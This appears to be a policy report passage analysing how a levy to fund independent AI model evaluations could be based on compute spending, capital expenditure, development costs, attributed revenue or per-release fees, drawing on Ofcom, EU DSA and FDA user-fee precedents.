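Moving a computing contract abroad is much cheaper than moving the chips. A foreign affiliate could sign with a foreign provider that owes the fund nothing, and customers do use overseas computing when enough is at stake. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, cites reports that Chinese companies train models in countries such as Malaysia to get around US limits on chip exports. Trump's planned tax would discourage American companies from building data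 centers abroad, but as of November the White House had given no details of how it would work.

A developer could also switch to smaller providers if the law required only the largest to collect. The five biggest cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but the five don't include CoreWeave or SpaceX. Making the developer liable for the levy on all the computing its corporate group uses anywhere would solve both problems. Providers covered by the law would collect their part, and the developer would declare and pay the rest.

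### Telling frontier AI from other work

A levy on every large cloud customer, or a general charge on AI computing, would also fall on banks, film studios and drug companies. Sorting spending by data center doesn't work well either. Deutscher points out that Amazon runs general-purpose workloads in data centers that also hold many graphics chips. Senator Mark Warner's bill, one of those Lautz and colleagues criticize, would cover data centers used "at least 20 percent" for AI but doesn't explain how to measure that share.

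A list of covered developers avoids most of this for OpenAI and Anthropic, because AI is their whole business and the levy can apply to their full bill. It doesn't help with Google or Meta. Meta uses much of its computing to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab used between 33 and 80 percent of a working fleet of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Depending on the true share, Meta would declare between about 0.6 million and 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

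Meta presumably knows more than Epoch AI does about how it uses its own compute, but it would also decide how to count a model that serves both a chatbot and an advertising system. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers can detect the broad type of a workload but can't verify finer details without access to the customer's code and data. In this case, Meta would be both the provider and the customer.

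### Putting a price on owned chips

The obvious repair is to charge owners as if they had rented their chips:

imputed spending = chips × hours × rental price per chip-hour

Google DeepMind's 1.58 million H100 equivalents would run for about 13.8 billion chip-hours in a year. At $1.30 per chip-hour, the imputed spending is $18 billion, and a 0.126 percent levy would raise about $23 million.

The price is hard to choose. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes are newer models equal to about 280,000 H100s. That works out at $4.50 an hour for each H100 equivalent. Scarcer chips and different contract terms may account for much of the increase. At $4.50 an hour, the levy on Google DeepMind's computing would be about $78 million. Google could reasonably object that its own chips cost much less to run, and Epoch AI puts that cost below $1 an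 hour.

A calculation based on the owner's costs would be steadier. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes one for a tax on the gross receipts of data center operators, whose proceeds would mainly help workers whom AI displaces. If a company supplied computing to itself or to a business it partly owned, the tax would fall on at least a "deemed minimum" amount:

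deemed minimum = part of the cost of the assets + yearly running costs + a profit markup

Suppose a data center cost $10 billion, lasts five years and costs $0.5 billion a year to run. Spreading the purchase evenly gives $2 billion a year, and a 20 percent markup on the $2.5 billion total gives $3 billion. If the owner successfully argued that the equipment would last six years, the amount would fall to $2.6 billion. The $0.4 billion difference gives the owner a reason to argue, but it is much smaller than the gap between rental prices.

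The staff proposal would apply this test to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to facilities where a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services uses more than half the facility. Financing or guarantees that amount to control would also count, which could cover deals between cloud companies and the developers they invest in. Lautz and colleagues complain that this last rule could reach almost anyone with a complicated financial arrangement. If a levy applied to five developers, the collector could examine each arrangement individually. The Senate staff left open how to treat data centers outside the United States. Senator Ron Wyden released draft legislative text in October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

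### Charging for the chips when someone buys them

A government could put a levy directly on computing equipment, regardless of who uses it or whether they rent it. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) includes a tax on computer equipment and a tariff on AI chips.

The Canadian province of Alberta has enacted a charge on computing equipment in data centers that connect to the electricity grid and draw at least 75 megawatts. *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development* (Ignasiak, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate as 2 percent of the equipment's value. The rate falls to 1 percent if a center brings all its own new power. A center with $5 billion of equipment and no power of its own would owe $100 million a year, more than the whole evaluation budget in the starting case.

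However, Alberta's charge may raise little extra money in the long run. It starts on December 31, 2026, and companies can deduct all of it from their provincial income tax, according to the law firm BLG (2026). The charge therefore has no net cost for a data center once it is profitable and pays that tax. An evaluation levy with the same credit would in effect take its money from general taxation.

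The right payer for an equipment charge is also hard to identify. The Logic describes companies that provide only the building and the power, while their clients install their own servers. A charge on chips would have to fall on their owner, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is a cloud company with many other customers. The collector couldn't tell at the time of sale which chips a frontier developer would use. It would have to charge for all of them or give refunds later, which brings back the problem of separating the workloads.

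### A share of capital expenditure

A proposal for a pooled fund has the same weakness. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. The fund, not the company, would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie hoped that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would start the fund, so contributions would be voluntary at first.

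They estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million, based on capital expenditure of $19 billion to $100 billion. The arithmetic is correct, since 0.05 percent of that expenditure is $9.5 million to $50 million. But the expenditure figures seem to be the companies' total capital spending, not only the part for general-purpose AI that the rule would cover.

Capital spending has since grown enormously. The table applies the same 0.05 percent to the 2026 forecasts in Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

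| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | $110m |
| Google | $195–205bn | $98–103m |
| Microsoft | $170bn | $85m |
| Meta | $135–145bn | $68–73m |
| Total | $720–740bn | $360–370m |

The total is nearly four times the $93 million starting case. If only half of the spending were for general-purpose AI, the contributions would still be about twice what the evaluators need. In the third quarter the four companies spent 84 percent more than a year earlier, and nothing suggests that evaluation costs rose as fast. The proceeds would fall just as quickly if the investment boom ended, perhaps while the evaluators still had as many models to test. Delays would also reduce the proceeds. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and that cut would take $2.5 million from the fund.

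The levy would also fall on the wrong companies. Amazon and Microsoft, neither of which is among Epoch AI's five developers, would contribute $195 million. OpenAI would owe almost nothing on its $50 billion of computing because it rents that computing, and rent is generally an operating expense, not a capital one. Anthropic would also owe almost nothing. Amazon could try to recover its contribution through higher prices, but it would probably spread the cost over all its customers, including those with no connection to frontier AI.

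A developer that owned chips could avoid the charge in the same way. If it let a cloud company outside the scheme buy $10 billion of computers it had planned to buy itself, then rented them, it would save $5 million and use the same computers.

### Development spending as the base

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, treats buying and renting compute alike in its definition of "AI-related development expenditures". The definition covers money a company pays or owes for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", whether the company records it as an expense or an investment. The bill uses this amount only to decide which developers are large enough for its stricter duties. A levy on this amount would also cover salaries and data, so a developer couldn't reduce what it owes much by replacing chips with researchers.

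Some companies already report amounts close to this. OpenAI's research and development expenses were $19 billion in 2025, including about $8 billion for computing. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion in a category that is mainly shared AI research but also includes philanthropy and some legal costs. If the levy were based on those amounts, the two companies would owe similar sums, which seems more sensible than charging Google about $100 million and OpenAI nothing.

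The definition would need several changes before anyone calculated a levy from it. It includes spending on security and evaluation, so a developer would owe slightly more for protecting or testing its models. It covers all AI, including Meta's advertising systems. It doesn't mention the cost of serving customers, so auditors would again have to separate training from inference.

The law would also have to specify how to count capital spending. If a developer buys $10 billion of chips, the law could count the whole price in the first year or spread it over the chips' life as depreciation. Counting it all at once would make the levy base jump with every new data center, and counting both the purchase and the later depreciation would charge for the same chips twice. Depreciation alone is the better choice because it treats a developer that owns chips roughly the same as one that rents them.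 Payments between affiliates would have to cancel out so that the same spending isn't counted twice.

Developers would have to calculate this base themselves, and an auditor would check the result. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the auditor could compare the computing costs with statements from Microsoft, Amazon and the other providers. For Google and Meta, it could check the total against chip purchases and electricity use. But the split between the AI lab and the rest of the company would come from each company's own records, and most disputes would probably be about that split.

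## Can revenue be attributed to frontier models?

A levy collector could treat nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue as coming from frontier models, because the two companies sell little else. Google and Meta put their models into search, office software and advertising, and neither company's accounts show how much revenue comes from the models. The law would have to specify a formula for estimating that revenue, and reasonable formulas give very different results.

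### The case for revenue

A company already has to measure its revenue for its auditors, its shareholders and the tax authorities. Anthropic's figures became much easier to check in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

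A developer that is selling shares also has a good reason not to understate its revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, so reporting lower sales to save a few tens of millions of dollars in levies would make little sense. The complaints so far have been about overstated revenue. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* reports that an internal OpenAI memo accused Anthropic of overstating its revenue. But investors mostly care about the total, so they give a company much less reason to be careful about how it divides that total between AI and everything else.

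Revenue is also a rough measure of ability to pay. In September, Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to exceed $65 billion this year, and OpenAI expected its own to exceed $40 billion (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026)). A levy of 0.089 percent on the combined $105 billion, or 89 cents per $1,000 of sales, would raise the starting case's $93 million.

Revenue grows with use, too. A widely used model can do more damage when something goes wrong, so it seems fair for its developer to pay more, though not in proportion. But revenue can grow far too fast for a levy set at a fixed percentage. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), bringing its total for the first nine months to about $33 billion, more than 80 times its revenue for all of 2024. Evaluation costs have surely not grown that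 much, so a revenue levy, like a compute levy, should start from a budget for evaluation.

### Gross and net sales

Developers can count revenue from even a plain sale of model access in two ways. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. Anthropic records everything those customers pay as its own revenue and lists the cloud companies' cut as a sales and marketing cost. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI records only its own 20 percent share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. OpenAI also gives Microsoft 20 percent of its other revenue, but reports that revenue before deducting Microsoft's share. Its accounts therefore mix gross figures (the full price) with net ones (what the company keeps).

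Suppose that customers buy $100 million of model access and the levy is 0.1 percent of the developer's reported revenue:

| Sale | Revenue the developer reports | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, through a cloud company | $100m | $100,000 |
| OpenAI's models, through Azure | $20m | $20,000 |
| OpenAI's models, directly from OpenAI | $100m | $100,000 |

Both methods can be correct. Under US accounting standards, a company reports the full price if it is the "principal" in a sale and only its share if it is an "agent". Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test is mainly who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. She added that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the arguments they make to the regulator.

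The choice of accounting method affects each company's total levy by less than the fivefold gap in the table. Reporting gross would add up to $8 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue, according to a person familiar with the numbers cited by Semafor. At a 20 percent share, that implies about $10 billion of Azure sales, of which OpenAI reports $2 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic split $93 million in proportion to the revenue figures in Axios, OpenAI pays $35.4 million and Anthropic $57.6 million. Adding the $8 billion raises OpenAI's bill to $39.5 million and lowers Anthropic's to $53.5 million. OpenAI's accounting could therefore save it around $4 million a year at Anthropic's expense, though this is approximate because the estimates may come from different months.

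Switching Anthropic to net reporting wouldn't make its revenue comparable to OpenAI's. A source told Axios that the switch would lower Anthropic's revenue by only about 6 to 10 percent. Microsoft pays for the computing behind its Azure sales, so the 20 percent OpenAI receives is closer to a royalty, with few costs to deduct from it.

The better rule is to count what the final customer pays for access to the model, whichever company sells it, because the evaluators have the same model to test either way. OpenAI could calculate this by dividing its share of the Azure revenue by 0.2. On the $100 million sale, it would owe $100,000, or 0.5% of the $20 million it keeps. OpenAI might object to paying a levy on money it never receives.

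The collector must then avoid charging the same money again when it reaches the cloud company. Where's Your Ed At's *Am I Meant To Be Impressed*, by a persistent critic of the industry, quotes annualized AI revenue of $37 billion at Microsoft and $15 billion at Amazon. It attributes more than 71 percent of Microsoft's figure to OpenAI and 80 percent of Amazon's to Anthropic. A levy on all AI revenue would charge once when a customer pays OpenAI and again when OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, a paper that compares companies' disclosures, subtracts OpenAI's sales through Azure from Microsoft's reported AI revenue to remove the overlap. A levy could avoid double charging in a similar way by applying only to the developer of each model.

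A different rule makes sense when another company builds the model into its own product. If a software company pays Anthropic $10 million for model access and sells $50 million of coding software that relies on it, counting the $10 million is enough, because the software company added the rest of the value. But this gives developers and their cloud partners a reason to present resale as a new product. A cloud company could put a thin layer of its own software over a model so that the levy applies only to the wholesale price. The law would need to treat a product as resale if most of what the customer buys is the model's output.

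### Models that earn nothing directly

Anthropic is the easiest developer to charge because its revenue comes from subscriptions and metered use of its models, and it sells no advertising. Some of that revenue comes from smaller models that the levy might not cover, but separating it out isn't worth the trouble when a single subscription gives access to several models.

Revenue is harder to attribute to a frontier model when the model is bundled into another product. When Google shows an AI-written summary above its search results, the user pays nothing and the revenue comes from advertisements on the same page. Some of those advertisements would have been there without the summary. The summary may also keep a user from switching to a rival chatbot, but no accounting system records the revenue this protects. Google and Meta don't publish their AI revenue separately.

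A developer earns no revenue from using its own model internally. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. A developer following that plan could keep its best model for its own researchers and owe no levy on it. The law could impute revenue by multiplying the number of tokens the developer uses internally by its public price. At $10 per million tokens, a developer that used a trillion tokens a day would have $3.65 billion of imputed revenue a year. However, the collector would then have to meter the developer's computing, and a revenue levy is attractive partly because it avoids that.

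Developers that publish their models' weights can also have little revenue relative to the testing their models need. Most of the income from such a model may go to hosting companies and firms that build on it, like Cursor. A levy could count Cursor's revenue if Cursor had changed the model substantially. But the levy would collect almost nothing for a dangerous model that thousands of people run on their own machines.

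### Three rules for one bundled product

A company can quickly stop pricing its models separately, which makes the revenue from them harder to identify. Until January 2025, a business customer on the standard plan for Google's office software paid $12 a month for each user and could add Google's Gemini models for another $20. Google then included Gemini in the plan and raised the price to $14.

Suppose a company with $50 billion of total revenue sells such a plan to 10 million people at $14 a month, earning $1.68 billion a year from it. The table applies a 0.1 percent levy under different attribution rules.

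| Rule | Calculation | Attributable revenue | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-firm revenue | Everything the company sells | $50bn | $50m |
| Stand-alone prices | $20 ÷ ($20 + $12) = 62.5% of the plan | $1.05bn | $1.05m |
| Share of cost | AI takes 30% of the cost of running the plan | $504m | $504,000 |
| Share of usage | AI features account for 5% of what users do | $84m | $84,000 |

The cost and usage shares are invented, but none of the rules is absurd. The company could also argue that only the $2 price increase came from AI, which would give $240 million of revenue attributed to AI and a levy of $240,000.

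**Whole-firm revenue** leaves almost no room for dispute and is the best measure of what a company can afford, but it has little to do with AI. Under such a levy, SpaceX's acquisition of xAI would have added rocket and satellite revenue to the levy base even though xAI's models had not changed. The obvious way to avoid the levy is to move the AI lab into a separate company that has little revenue and licenses its models cheaply to the parent. Counting the whole corporate group's revenue would prevent this, but the group could still sell enough of the lab that the law no longer treated the two as related.

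**Stand-alone prices** are already used in ordinary accounting, where companies often divide the price of a bundle in proportion to what its parts would cost separately. But the company sets these prices, so it could lower its levy by changing them. If the company in the example cut the stand-alone price of its AI product to $5, the AI share would fall to 5 ÷ 17, or 29 percent, and the levy on the plan would drop from $1.05 million to $494,000. The cut would cost the company little if hardly anyone bought the AI product alone. The company could also stop selling the product separately, as Google did, presumably for ordinary commercial reasons. The collector would then have to use an old price or a competitor's.

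**A share of cost or usage** reflects what the product does, but the company keeps all the records. It could assign the AI system's computing to another department, or send routine requests to a small model that the levy doesn't cover. A usage share also depends on what counts as a use. If opening a document and drafting a ten-page report each count as one action, the AI share will be tiny. Cost is harder to manipulate, but measuring it requires dividing up a company's computing, which is also the problem with a levy on compute spending at Google and Meta.

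A cruder alternative is to set fixed percentages in the rules. The levy could count all revenue from direct access to models, perhaps a quarter of revenue from software that includes them, and a few percent of advertising revenue. The percentages would be arbitrary, and companies would lobby over them while the rules were being written. Afterward, companies would have little to dispute except which category a product belongs in.

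### How Ofcom apportions revenue

The closest working precedent comes from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. It recovers the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act from the companies it oversees, in proportion to their "qualifying worldwide revenue". Section 85 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) allows regulations to define which amounts count, and these can include amounts that belong to other companies in the same group.

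The definition covers worldwide revenue that is "referable" to the relevant parts of a regulated service. The law firm Wiggin (2025) says these are the parts where people may encounter user-generated content, search results or regulated pornography. Pinsent Masons (2025), also a law firm, says the revenue can come from advertising, subscriptions, one-off payments, or goods and services.

If a company can't attribute revenue directly to those parts, it must apportion it by a "just and reasonable" method, a minister told Parliament (Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Qualifying Worldwide Revenue) Regulations 2025*). The company chooses the method and sends Ofcom its revenue estimate with supporting evidence (Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom sets out fees and penalties regime under the Online Safety Act* (2025)).

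Suppose a company sells a $10 subscription that covers a video site with user uploads, which the Act regulates, and a music library, which it doesn't. If subscribers spend 30 percent of their time on the videos, the company could report $3 of the $10 as revenue from the video site. If the video site sells for $8 on its own and the music library for $4, dividing the $10 in proportion to those prices would give $6.67. Both methods seem reasonable, and the company would presumably prefer to report $3.

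Companies pay Ofcom's fees only if their qualifying revenue is at least £250 million. In *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, Kendall (2025) also approved an exemption for companies with less than £10 million of revenue from UK users. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* gives 2026/27 as the first charging year, so there is no record yet of how often Ofcom rejects a company's method.

Three features of the scheme matter for an AI levy.

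- Ofcom draws its line around parts of a service, not around what a feature contributes. A similar AI rule would count all the revenue from any page where a frontier model's output may appear. This is easy to apply, but a single AI summary could bring in most of Google's search advertising, which earns more than $200 billion a year. If Google, Anthropic and OpenAI shared a budget on that basis, Google would pay about two-thirds of it.
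- The same revenue figure sets the maximum fine for breaking the Act, according to Ofcom's *Statement* on fees and penalties. A company that persuades Ofcom to accept a lower figure therefore also limits its fines, which can be far larger than the fee. An AI law should probably keep the two separate, so that companies don't fight over a small levy to protect themselves from a large penalty.
- Fees for 2026/27 depend on revenue from 2024. That delay is reasonable for an established social network, but it would have an AI levy charge Anthropic on $386 million, about 1 percent of what it earned in the first nine months of 2026. Its older rivals would pay the difference. An AI levy would need provisional bills from recent quarters, with a correction once the audited figures arrive.

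### The Sanders bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders would avoid most apportionment by breaking up companies. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would impose an excise tax on companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI businesses, counting related companies as one. AI businesses include data centers, computing equipment, advanced robotics and "AI services", defined as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations.

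The bill would require each covered company to separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days, but it has no rule for dividing the receipts from a bundled product. The separated company could not do other work, share directors with non-AI companies or belong to one. If Google's search business had to buy model access from a separate AI company, the agreed price would show the attributable revenue directly. But someone would still have to decide whether a search page with AI summaries belongs to the search business or the AI business.

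Separation is far too drastic for an evaluation levy of less than 0.1 percent of revenue. The bill also requires a much less precise measure of receipts than a levy would, because the tax is half of the company's shares, not a percentage of its receipts. Receipts only determine whether a company is covered, so a 20 percent error in measuring them wouldn't matter for a company with billions in sales.

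The bill's reporting rule would be more useful. Businesses that buy large amounts of AI services or equipment would have to tell the tax authorities how much they bought and from whom. The minimum, set elsewhere in the tax code, rises with inflation and is now a little over $30 million. These reports would give a levy collector an independent check on developers' sales to big customers. But a customer that bought OpenAI's models through Azure would name Microsoft as the seller, so a levy law should also require cloud companies to report their sales by developer.

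### The EU's fee and its cap

The European Commission shares out its costs by users instead of revenue under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It supervises the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and charges their owners an annual fee. It starts by dividing its estimated costs equally among the designated services (European Commission). It then adjusts each share for the number of users and the number of days the service was on the list. Finally, it applies a cap:

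fee ≤ 0.05% × the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year

The European Commission (2023) describes this as a cap on what each provider pays. The cap is zero for a provider that made a loss, however many users it has.

In 2025 the Commission charged €54.8 million in fees, and every provider paid by the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The fees have also led to a lot of litigation. Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, complaining among other things that profitable firms carried the cost while loss-making platforms with many users were exempt (Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025)).

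The EU's General Court ruled for both companies on September 10, 2025, but on a narrower point. The Commission had estimated user numbers itself, with data from the outside firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb, rather than rely on the platforms' own counts, which used different methods and were partly confidential. It attached the method to each company's bill. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers companies reported, or asked for more information if it doubted them.

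In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method. The fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, so consistency across companies mattered more than any company's exact number. However, the court held that the method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission had to put it in a delegated act. This is a type of regulation on which the Commission must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the member states can object. The court rejected the Commission's argument that it would have to keep updating such a detailed regulation.

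The court annulled the two companies' fee decisions but kept them in force, so neither company got its money back. The Commission has up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final to fix the method. The judges did not decide whether the outside data was a fair measure (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). They also did not rule on TikTok's separate challenge to how the Commission applies the cap.

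The Commission appealed the Meta judgment on November 20, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*), and the TikTok judgment is also under appeal. By March 2026, eleven cases over the fees were pending, including new ones from Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando. Disputes over counting users were still unresolved in August (Brandstätter 2026, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*). The companies are still contesting a fee that averages around €2.3 million a year per designated service, so AI developers would probably contest an attribution rule too.

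A formal regulation should therefore set an AI levy's attribution method before the first bill goes out. New York's RAISE Act is vulnerable on this point because it does not define the levy's base. The court's reasoning about relative size also applies to Ofcom's approach. If developers share a fixed budget and each chooses its own "just and reasonable" method, a developer that picks a favorable one passes part of its bill to the others, so applying one crude formula to every developer may be fairer than using several careful ones.

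### Developers that lose money

The EU's cap would work badly for AI because it depends on net income, and a rise in a developer's valuation could create a loss that removes its levy. Anthropic reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, so it would owe nothing in 2026. It would probably owe nothing in 2027 either, because it lost another $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came mostly from revaluing notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

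The size of the levy depends heavily on which measure of income the law uses. The table applies a rate of 0.05 percent to several of Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, as reported by Rijo and Tully.

| Measure | Amount | Cap at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | −$80.7bn | $0 |
| Operating income | −$0.69bn | $0 |
| Adjusted operating income, without stock pay and some other costs | $1.62bn | $0.8m |
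| Cash from operations | $3.93bn | $2.0m |
| Revenue | $16.3bn | $8.1m |

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford a levy. A loss in this industry often means a company is investing heavily or its value is rising quickly, and neither reduces the need to evaluate its models.

A levy cap based on net income could also leave the evaluators short of money. Suppose three developers have to cover $93 million, and one has net income of $100 billion while the other two report losses. The profitable developer pays at most $50 million and the others pay nothing. Even if the law passes the others' shares to the profitable developer, the evaluators are still $43 million short.

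If legislators want a cap to protect smaller firms, they should base it on revenue and set it well above the expected rate. A cap of 0.2 percent wouldn't affect Anthropic or OpenAI at their current sales, but it would limit the levy on a developer with $500 million of revenue to $1 million. A lab that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue would owe nothing, so a revenue levy would also need a minimum charge for every developer it covers.

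## Should developers pay for each release, as drug companies pay for each application?

A fee for each release should supply only a minor part of an evaluation levy. It charges developers for the work they create, but most of an evaluator's costs don't depend on how many models developers release, and a developer can often choose whether to call a change a release. The best-known fee of this kind is the application fee that US drug companies pay, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now sets to raise only a fifth of its prescription drug fee revenue.

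### The case for a release fee

A new model creates work for evaluators, and a release fee charges the model's developer for that work. The collector doesn't have to count computing operations or decide how much of Google's advertising revenue to attribute to AI. Launches are usually public, so a developer can't easily hide one. The fee would also apply to some developers that other levies miss. A lab with no revenue would pay, and so would Cursor when it released a capable model built on another company's, even if the model fell below a compute threshold.

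However, this argument supports only a fee equal to the cost of the extra work. In the cost model's starting case, evaluations and update checks account for only $33 million of the $93 million budget, and the rest is fixed. If fees on the 12 fully evaluated models had to cover the whole budget, each fee would be $7.75 million, nearly four times the $2 million it costs to evaluate one model.

### How drug fees moved away from applications

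Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992 so that FDA could charge drug companies for part of the cost of reviewing their products. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application in 1992, while the median approval now takes 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs. The Chamber, a business lobby, credits the fees for this improvement. They probably account for much of it because they paid for reviewers, but the Chamber compares an average with a median and doesn't separate out other changes at FDA. By law, the fees add to the money FDA gets from Congress and can't replace it.

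Drug companies originally paid four kinds of fee. They paid for each application and for each supplement, which is a request to change an approved drug, such as by adding a new use. They also paid yearly for each establishment that made drugs and for each product on the market. FDA still charges all four fees for animal drugs, plus a fee on the companies themselves, known as sponsors (FDA's *Animal Drug User Fee Rates and Payment Procedures for Fiscal Year 2027*).

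Congress changed the fees for human drugs in the FDA Reauthorization Act of 2017, which BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) lists as one of the program's renewals. From fiscal year 2018, companies stopped paying for supplements, and a single annual "program fee" on approved products replaced the establishment and product fees. Application fees now supply 20 percent of the revenue and program fees 80 percent. MedPath's *FDA Initiates PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process with Public Meeting and Assessment Report* says the shift toward the annual fee was made for stability.

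The number of applications varies a lot from year to year. FDA counts them in full-fee equivalents, so an application that pays half the fee counts as half. It received 78.9 in 2021 and 45.1 in 2022, a fall of 43 percent. FDA based the fiscal 2026 fee on a ten-year average of 66.5. If only 45.1 arrived, application fees would fall about $100 million short, or 6 percent of all fee revenue. If application fees had to raise all of the revenue, the shortfall would be $500 million.

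### How FDA sets the fee

FDA first works out how much it needs to collect and then divides that total by the number of fees it expects:

application fee = (20% × total) ÷ expected full-fee applications

program fee = (80% × total) ÷ expected product fees

The total starts from a base amount in the law. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows each adjustment:

| Step | Fiscal 2026 |
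|---|---|
| Base revenue | $1,434.4m |
| Inflation, 5.03% | +$72.2m |
| Hiring and retention of staff | +$4.0m |
| Capacity planning (workload) | $0 |
| Extra positions listed in the law | +$4.9m |
| Operating reserve | $0 |
| Additional direct costs | +$40.6m |
| Total | $1,556.0m |

The inflation step uses FDA's own payroll costs. Pay and benefits per employee had risen 5.45 percent a year on average and made up 63 percent of the cost of drug review, so they add 3.43 percentage points to the adjustment. Consumer prices around Washington had risen 4.32 percent a year, which adds 1.60 points when applied to the other 37 percent of costs. An AI evaluator would have even more reason to track pay separately, since it has to hire from the companies it tests.

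FDA uses a capacity planning adjustment to account for changes in its workload. It forecasts how many applications, supplements, meetings and other tasks it will handle. It then estimates how many staff that work will require, using records of how long employees spend on each kind of task, and compares the result with the staff it has. Managers check whether FDA could hire and use the extra people, and FDA converts the remaining need into dollars. For fiscal 2026, its main drug center expected 127 original applications, up from 115 two years earlier, but FDA decided that the fees it already expected would pay for any additional staff.

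Those forecasts also show that little of the center's work arrives as applications. Besides the 127 applications, the center expected 2,574 manufacturing supplements and 3,843 meetings with companies, and had to follow 10,758 experimental drugs in commercial development. An AI evaluator would probably have a similar mix, with a few large evaluations and many smaller jobs that wouldn't count as releases.

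FDA keeps an operating reserve in case fee revenue falls short. For fiscal 2026, it had to raise fees if the reserve would cover less than 10 weeks of operations and lower them if it would cover more than 14. One week of operations cost $29.1 million. FDA expected to start the year with $299.6 million, or 10.3 weeks, so it did not adjust fees.

FDA set the application fee at $4,682,003 by dividing a fifth of the total, $311.2 million, by the 66.469 applications it expected. It divided the other four-fifths, $1,244.8 million, by the 2,815 product fees it expected, which gave a product fee of $442,213. When setting the fees for 2023 and 2024, FDA forgot to subtract refunded applications from its past counts, which made the average number of applications too high and the application fee too low.

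For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists fees of $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data, $2,300,376 for one that doesn't, and $416,857 for each product. The application fees fell 1.7 percent from the year before and the product fee fell 5.7 percent, although the base revenue rose to $1,515.4 million (RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*). FDA must therefore have expected more payers, needed smaller adjustments, or both. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027 Gulp* (2026) suggests that staff cuts and a recovery in applications may explain the lower fees.

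The new base equals the fiscal 2026 total before direct costs, so inflation and staffing increases carry forward into every later year. This keeps funding in line with a growing payroll but makes an early overestimate hard to remove.

### Waivers, refunds and bundling

FDA can waive a fee to protect public health, or when the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation, for example because a company has little money. A small business can get a waiver for its first application. Drugs for rare diseases pay no application fee unless the application also covers a more common disease. These exceptions reduce application fees much more than annual program fees. For fiscal 2026, FDA forecast 140 original applications across two of its centers but planned on the equivalent of only 66.5 full fees. It expected waivers, refunds and exemptions to remove 5 percent of the bills for the annual program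 fee.

Waivers would be riskier in a levy with few payers. If one of 12 new models didn't have to pay, the fee for the other 11 would have to rise by 9 percent. A levy that copied the small business waiver would also have to count affiliates, or a developer could avoid the fee by setting up a new company for each model.

FDA refunds 75 percent of the application fee if it refuses to accept the application for review or if the company withdraws the application before FDA accepts it. If the company withdraws later, FDA may refund some or all of the fee if it hasn't done substantial work. A company whose drug FDA turns down can usually resubmit the application without paying a second fee. The resubmission rule would suit AI well, because a developer could fix a fault that evaluators found and have the new version retested at no extra charge.

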